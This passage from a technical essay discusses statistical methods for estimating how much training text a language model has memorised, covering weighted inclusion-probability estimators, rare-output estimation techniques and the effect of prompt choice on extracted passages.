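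Suppose one prompt in a million leads a model to produce a certain passage half the time, and any other prompt does so with probability 10⁻¹². The passage's inclusion probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, nearly all of it from the rare prompts. A sample of 5,000 prompts has only a 0.5% chance of including one of them. If it includes none, the estimated inclusion probability is 10⁻¹², which is 500,000 times too low. The passage then gets 500,000 times too much weight, which pushes the estimate of memorised text up. For search engines, the usual error makes the estimate of index size too low.

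In principle, the method Bar-Yossef and Gurevich used to correct degrees also works for a model. A researcher could keep prompting the model until a passage appeared again and use the number of attempts as its weight. But this would take many more attempts than it does for a search index, because nothing narrows the choice of prompts the way a page's text narrows the list of queries. A passage with an inclusion probability of one in a billion would take a billion attempts on average.

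Testing every prompt is possible only if the source is small. Nasr and colleagues took their prompts from 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. If a token averages four bytes, that text contains about 25 million five-token blocks, so an exact average would require scoring each passage 25 million times. This is feasible for a few passages but not for the hundreds of thousands that a long run produces.

Scoring a passage directly after the prompt gives only the probability that the output begins with it, but a 50-gram can start at any of 207 positions in a 256-token output. The researcher would also have to generate outputs and compute the passage's probability at each position. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of appearances, which can replace the inclusion probability if the researcher counts every appearance.

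Outsiders usually have neither the weights nor the token probabilities of a closed model, so they can estimate a passage's inclusion probability only from how often it appears in the model's output. Most of the passages they find will have appeared only once.

### A weighted count of memorised passages

Suppose a researcher does know the inclusion probabilities. Each draw consists of one random prompt and one output, from which the researcher records at most one memorised passage. If passage i has inclusion probability πᵢ, each appearance counts as 1/πᵢ, and the estimate after n draws is

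estimated total = (1/n) × sum of 1/πᵢ over all the memorised passages drawn.

Passage i appears n × πᵢ times on average, and each appearance adds 1/(n × πᵢ), so it contributes 1 to the expected total. The same reasoning justifies counting each appearance of a page as 1/degree.

Both are versions of an estimator that the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies it to text drawn from a language model to measure how much two models differ. The version for memorised passages is derived from the same principle and is not an established method.

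Suppose a model has memorised 1,001 passages. One has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in each draw, and the other 1,000 each have a 1 in 10¹² chance. A researcher makes a million draws.

The common passage appears about 10,000 times. Each appearance adds 100 divided by a million, so together they add about 1. The chance that any of the rare passages appears is 1,000 × 1,000,000 / 10¹², or 0.1%. If one does, it adds 10¹² divided by a million, which is a million.

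| Rare passages drawn | Share of runs | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | About 1 |
| One | 0.1% | About 1,000,001 |

The average over all runs is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000,001, or about 1,001, so the estimator is unbiased. But almost everyone who used it would conclude that the model had memorised one passage. They would not see the mistake in their data, because the usual calculation would give a standard error of about 0.01 in a typical run.

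The true variance is

(sum of 1/πᵢ over all memorised passages − N²) / n,

where N is the number of memorised passages. In the example this gives a standard deviation of about 32,000, almost all of it from the rare passages. Another version of the estimator counts each distinct passage once and divides by its chance of appearing at least once in the run. This removes the small error for the common passage, but a rare one still adds a million.

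With 100 billion draws, rare passages would appear about 100 times in all, and the weighted estimate would usually be within 20% of the true total. At 256 tokens per output, those draws would produce about 26 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as Nasr and colleagues generated in their longest run. The researcher would have seen only about 96 distinct passages, so the weights would raise the estimate well above the raw count. Chao1 would also give about 1,000 here because the rare passages are all equally likely, but only the weighted estimate would remain unbiased if their probabilities differed.

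This problem is less severe for search engines because a page's inclusion probability cannot be arbitrarily small. At least one query in the pool returns each page the pool covers, so the chance that a random query returns that page is at least one divided by the pool size. The 2009 experiment used a pool of 2.37 billion queries. With a pool of that size, a limit of 1,000 results per query, 10 billion reachable pages and exact degrees, a million random queries would give a standard error of at most about 1.5%, however unevenly the queries returned the pages.

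### What known probabilities can and cannot do

*Support Size Estimation* (2022) describes a result by Onak and Sun on counting distinct items when each draw also reveals the item's probability. They showed that about 1/ε² draws are necessary and sufficient for an error of at most ε × n, where n is large enough that every item has a probability of at least 1/n. An error of at most 1% of n therefore takes on the order of 10,000 draws, regardless of n.

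An error of 1% of n can still be large. In the example with 1,001 passages, n is 10¹², so the error is 10 billion passages. Looking up the probabilities of items that have not appeared would not help much, because *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (2014) proved that the number of queries must still grow as 1/ε².

Approximate probabilities are even less useful. *Learning-based Support Estimation in Sublinear Time* (2021) assumes that each reported probability is within a fixed factor of the true one. The number of draws its algorithm needs again grows with n, and almost in proportion to n if the permitted error is small. It therefore matters whether errors in the passages' estimated probabilities are random and average out, or make all the weights too high or too low.

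A researcher could instead estimate the smallest number of items that account for nearly all of the probability, an easier target studied in *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (2022). This works well if very rare items don't matter. In the example, however, the common passage makes up all but a ten-millionth of the copying, so this number is 1.

Counting only passages above a minimum inclusion probability may be more useful. Cooper and colleagues similarly propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for memorised passages that a model is nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts. Their tests used the passages' true openings as prompts, but researchers could apply the same idea to random prompts.

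Suppose 10,000 memorised passages each have a one in 10 million chance of appearing in any draw. A million draws would reveal fewer than a tenth of them, so the number found would be only a loose lower bound. Weighting by the known probabilities would usually give an estimate within about 6% of 10,000. This estimate would cover only the passages that random prompts can realistically extract, which may be far fewer than the model has memorised.

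The main objection to the method is that it requires both the model's token probabilities, to compute inclusion probabilities, and the training text, to confirm copies. Anyone who has both can test a random sample of training passages directly, without weighting the results. The weighted count is worth the extra work only for someone who wants to know how much text random prompts can extract.

### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

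Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a sample. They gave random sequences of 21 to 34 tokens to three small models, of one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. They ran about 4.3 billion sequences to find the true probabilities and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method they tested could run the model only 65,536 times.

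The most accurate methods used importance sampling. A program searched for inputs that led to the target token and drew those more often, then weighted each input by its original probability divided by its new one. Wu and Hilton introduced this bias on purpose and knew exactly how large it was, whereas search researchers had to work out a bias that came from the search engine.

Another of their methods can produce an estimate without finding an input that leads to the target token. It splits the model's internal activity for each input into two parts and combines each first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that lead to that token. It is correct only if the two parts are independent. The method did worse than importance sampling.

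Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them, while the combination method tends to overestimate their probability. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

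The researchers' own method estimates how often the model's internal activity gets part of the way to the rare target event, then how often activity that has got that far gets closer still, and multiplies the results. In similarly small models, this method was usually less biased than the combination method, but the combination method could score better when the researchers penalised underestimates more heavily.

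These techniques could help estimate a passage's inclusion probability, which is also an average over random inputs. Importance sampling would look for the few prompts that lead to the passage, which a plain sample of 5,000 would probably miss. But a 50-token passage is a much harder target than a single token, and Wu and Hilton list single-token outputs and independently chosen input tokens as the main limitations of their experiments.

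In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that a model would give a particular harmful answer to each of many requests. They found that most of the risk often came from a few requests, and that the highest chance rose predictably as they added requests. To forecast the risk for a larger set, they transformed the scale, fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small set, and extended the line. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the tests that involved misuse.

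They also forecast the chance that at least one of many requests would produce the answer. If the answer is a training passage and the requests are random prompts, this is the chance that the passage appears in a run. A researcher could average this forecast over a random sample of training passages to predict what share of the training text a long run would reveal. This again requires the training text and token probabilities. A typical forecast error, a factor of a few in either direction, would carry over to the prediction unless the errors cancelled out.

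All of these methods start with an output that the researcher specifies, so they can show how rare a known passage is, but not how many unknown passages a model has memorised. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that might find some of these unknown passages. It generates many outputs in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups. It then copies texts in groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The final estimate is unbiased no matter how the program groups the texts.

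For memorisation, the program could group unfinished texts by the length of their current match with the training text, then spend more of its effort on those already turning into copies. The weights would correct for this, but the researcher would still need each passage's inclusion probability to estimate the total.

The gains so far are small. In the researchers' main example, a model with 33 million weights had about a one in 80,000 chance of writing a toxic story after a fixed prompt. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and a version that grouped texts only by how toxic they already were was less than half as efficient. The rare passages in the 1,001-passage example are more than 10 million times less likely than these stories.

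Researchers can reuse the outputs if they later change what they are looking for, which could help if they decided to accept copies with a few changed words. When the team widened its definition of a toxic story, estimates from two methods that had concentrated on the original definition became about 60% too low, while the best new estimates stayed within about 2% of the reference value.

### Choosing prompts is like choosing a query pool

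A pool of English phrases will miss most Japanese pages, and English prompts will seldom make a model reproduce Danish text from its training data. If the results were weighted correctly, changing the pool of phrases or prompts would affect only the precision of the estimate, as long as the old and new pools could reach the same items. Few measurements of models weight their results, so their estimates depend directly on where the prompts came from.

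Barmina and colleagues showed this by changing the prompts while keeping each model, its decoding rule and its training text the same. They first used a program that scores similarity of meaning to confirm that the sentences chosen to resemble the training text were closer to it than everyday sentences. The chosen sentences were closer by only 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but they led to more long copies in all four comparisons. In ten attempts each, between 10.7% and 16.2% of them produced at least one long copy, compared with at most 7.2% of everyday sentences and between 21.1% and 35.9% of openings of training documents.

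The prompts also affected which passages the model produced. Empty prompts produced boilerplate, everyday sentences led to Bible passages and reading exercises, and an academic sentence could lead to the licence notice of an open-access journal. If someone used only one kind of prompt, their picture of what the model had memorised would depend on which kind they chose.

Rates alone do not show how much two sources overlap. If each produces long copies in 2% of outputs, the copies may be of the same licences or of entirely different texts. Comparing the distinct passages from each source would show how much they overlap. But estimating the total amount of memorised text from this overlap would again give too low a figure, because text that occurs many times in training is easier to draw from almost any source.

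Mixing several sources of prompts is a safer way to find more passages than relying on one. Suppose a passage has an inclusion probability of one in 10,000 with academic prompts and one in 10 billion with everyday sentences. If half the prompts come from each source, its chance is about one in 20,000. An equal mix of two sources can at most halve a passage's chance of appearing compared with the better source alone, and it can raise that chance many thousandfold compared with the worse one, as it does here.
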